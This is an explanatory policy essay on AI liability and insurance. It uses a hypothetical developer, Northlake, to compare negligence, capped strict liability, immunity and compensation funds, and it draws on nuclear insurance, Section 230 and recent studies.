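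The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, at an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident costs more than that, every owner contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and contributions total $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A further 5% charge on the owners brings the total above $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has committed only to consider whether more relief is necessary.

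The most serious American test so far was the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. In all, they paid about $71 million, roughly half of the private cover then available. The scheme delivered money quickly, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, and the industry-wide layer remained untested.

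Under another rule, Northlake is strictly liable, must carry $100 million of insurance, and is liable for no more than that amount in total. Elena and the other victims share the $100 million, so she gets $100,000, a quarter of her losses, without having to prove carelessness. A court would examine the cause of the accident and the size of the losses but would have little reason to examine Northlake's decisions.

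The cap removes most of the incentive to take care. If the premium matches the risk, installing the safeguard cuts Northlake's premium from $4 million a year to $1 million, a saving of $3 million, but the safeguard costs $8 million. The insurer has no reason to require the safeguard either, because its expected claims would fall by the same $3 million. Even if every victim claimed successfully, the cap would have to exceed $267 million for strict liability to make the safeguard worth buying.

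Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends this kind of scheme for frontier AI, but with a cap well above what a developer could pay by itself. He argues that such a cap needn't weaken deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits a firm's losses.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the developer, because a careful firm can avoid liability altogether. The case supports him only when the most the firm could lose falls within a certain range. If Northlake could lose at most $250 million and every harm led to payment, the safeguard would save it $7.5 million under strict liability and $10 million under negligence. Northlake would buy the safeguard only under negligence.

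The industry-wide layer gives other developers an incentive to make Northlake safer, which neither rule does. Suppose ten developers, including Northlake, share equally the $300 million of harm above Northlake's insurance. Elena then recovers in full. Northlake risks $130 million, so the safeguard saves it $3.9 million, still less than the safeguard costs. But the other nine developers together save $8.1 million, slightly more than the cost. They therefore have a reason to inspect Northlake and press it to install the safeguard, or to pay for it themselves.

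Nuclear companies do something similar through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout cites an episode in which the institute told a utility's board and the regulator that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, and both executives were removed as a result. AI developers compete directly and guard their unreleased models, so they may be less willing to let rivals inspect them.

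Insurers also find it harder to spread risk in AI than in most industries. They rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers pay for the losses of a few. If thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw can injure people at all of them at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found this shared dependence to be the clearest new obstacle to private insurance. Some insurers already advertise cover for inaccurate AI output, while others exclude generative AI from ordinary policies. These findings describe what insurers say in public, which may differ from what they pay.

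A compulsory scheme would also have to define what it covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". A chatbot that worsens a user's depression is harder to classify than a radiation leak, and Henson finds that traditional business policies typically don't cover mental and emotional harm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers improved safety in some cases but underpriced risk or encouraged superficial compliance in others. He works for an AI insurer, though he says it did not fund the research. He concludes that an insurance mandate should cover only catastrophic risks from a few major developers, preferably through an insurer the developers jointly own. He would not let a developer meet the mandate through a subsidiary that insures nobody else, since the risk would stay within the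 same company.

Under the assumptions made so far, only negligence leads Northlake to install the safeguard.

| Rule | Yearly saving from the $8 million safeguard | What Elena receives if Northlake leaves it out | Facts that reach a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, q = 0.7 | $11.2 million | Her full losses, seven times in ten | Northlake's conduct, unless the parties settle |
| Precedent requirement, q = 0.2 | $3.2 million | Nothing, as an early victim | Few, if the judge dismisses early |
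| Published protocol, q = 0.1 | $1.6 million | Nothing, unless she proves recklessness | Its conduct, if recklessness is plausible |
| Blanket immunity | None | Nothing | None |
| Fund with a flat tax | None | Most of her losses | The cause of the injury |
| Strict liability, $100 million cap | $3 million at most | $100,000 | The cause and the losses |

This result depends on q, the share of negligent harms that end in payment. If q were below one half, damages would not justify the safeguard under any of the six rules as specified here.

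### Other deterrents and mistaken juries

Suppose an accident would cost Northlake $100 million in lost business as well as any damages. The safeguard would then save another $3 million a year, and the q needed to justify it under negligence would fall from 0.5 to 0.31. Under blanket immunity, the lost business alone would have to exceed $267 million to justify the safeguard.

Concern for reputation therefore helps deter harm, but it partly depends on lawsuits. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of studies which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do. If so, a shield that ends suits before discovery weakens both deterrents. Customers also react more strongly to dangers they face themselves, but Northlake's customers are water companies, and Elena never chose its product.

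A regulator could order Northlake to install the safeguard. If the penalty for refusing were large enough, q would no longer matter. This is the best argument for combining a shield with regulation. Nuclear power and vaccines both have regulators that review safety in advance. But a regulator can only order precautions it knows about, while damages can also encourage Northlake to adopt a precaution that its engineers invented last month.

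Jury mistakes don't always hurt the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 U.S. participants to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI.

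Such shifts could change Northlake's decision. Suppose the jury wrongly assigns 40% of the fault to the water company, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Northlake then pays for 42% of the harm instead of 70%, and the safeguard saves it $6.7 million, too little to justify the expense. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the whole award from any company that deployed or used generative AI carelessly. That would protect Elena if one defendant couldn't pay. Participants in their study judged written scenarios online and alone, so a real jury, which hears evidence and deliberates, might divide the fault differently.

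Juries might also find careful firms liable. If they held Northlake liable for 30% of the accidents that happened despite the safeguard, the safeguard would still save it $10 million a year. Such mistakes would be unfair to Northlake, but in this example they wouldn't stop it from taking care.

Liability rules could also make Northlake take too much care. Suppose a second safeguard would cost $3 million and cut the remaining chance of injury from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, less than it costs. Northlake would not buy it under uncapped strict liability. Under negligence it might, if it were sure a jury would otherwise find it careless, because it would then avoid the $4 million it expected to pay. The overspending comes from uncertainty about the standard of care. A safe harbour for firms with the first safeguard would prevent it, while blanket immunity would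 remove the incentive to buy either safeguard.

Liability can also leave firms with less money to spend. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one company provides an AI model and others build products on it. Making the provider liable directly encourages safety spending, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which discourages that spending. The provider may also pass the whole cost of liability on through higher access fees, leaving safety spending unchanged. The mathematical model shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. Northlake's safeguard still has to save more than it costs, whatever the access fees are.

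### Choosing the terms of a shield

In *Removing Torts*, Grey (2025) argues that legislators should presume against immunity. Before granting it, they should identify the public interest it would serve, assess how serious the threat from lawsuits is, and consider how immunity would affect compensation, deterrence and the exposure of bad conduct. If some protection still seems justified, they should make it as narrow as possible.

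The first is what makes a firm lose its protection. If only recklessness does, Northlake can publish a protocol and leave out a cheap precaution. If a firm also loses protection by failing to take the precautions in its protocol, q could return to 0.7, provided the protocol includes the safeguard. Northlake shouldn't decide alone what the protocol includes, so an outside body would need to set or approve the minimum. Protection should also depend on testing for dangers.

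It makes sense to have Northlake prove that it met the conditions, because it has the records and Elena doesn't. This would also give Northlake a reason to keep good records. For negligence cases where a model clearly malfunctioned, Ramakrishnan considers requiring the developer to prove that it had been careful. If putting the burden of proof on Northlake raised q from 0.4 to 0.6, the saving from the safeguard would rise from $6.4 million to $9.6 million, enough to change the firm's decision.

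Causation can also be harder to prove when a developer releases its model for anyone to download. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but with a downloadable model, the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. As Ramakrishnan points out, this can give a developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. A law that presumed causation against firms that kept inadequate records would reduce that incentive, though it should not make them pay for attacks that plainly had nothing to do with their models.

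The timing of the ruling on the shield determines how much money a successful defence saves and how much the public learns. A judge can check early whether a firm published a document, but can't decide what its managers knew without evidence. One compromise is to limit discovery at first to the shield's conditions. Northlake would hand over its test records and proof that the safeguard was running, and a firm that had met the conditions could leave the suit without a trial. The statute should also specify whether a firm that loses this ruling can appeal at once. Courts had still not settled that question under Section 230 thirty years after Congress passed it.

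A victim who loses the right to sue the developer needs someone else to pay, and the two vaccine-injury programmes show how much the details of a compensation scheme matter. Legislators who set up a fund could publish a target for how quickly it decides claims, and restore the right to sue if it falls far behind. If they cap liability instead, they need to compare the cap with the cost of the precautions they want firms to take, because a $100 million cap was too low to make Northlake spend $8 million on them.

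An expiry date means a liability shield's supporters must win another vote to keep it. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065, while Section 230 has no end date. A House bill from December 2025 would end Section 230 on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it, but congress.wiki records no progress since the bill's introduction. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a resolution urging Congress to phase out Section 230 over two years. A statute that creates an AI liability shield should specify whether the shield covers systems released before it expires or only accidents that happen by then, because otherwise the parties will litigate that too.

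Five years is too short to judge the shield by counting accidents. Northlake has about an 82% chance of going five years without one even if it doesn't install the safeguard, compared with 95% if it does. Legislators deciding on renewal would learn more from near misses, such as dangerous doses that a water company's staff noticed in time, but the statute would have to require firms to report them.
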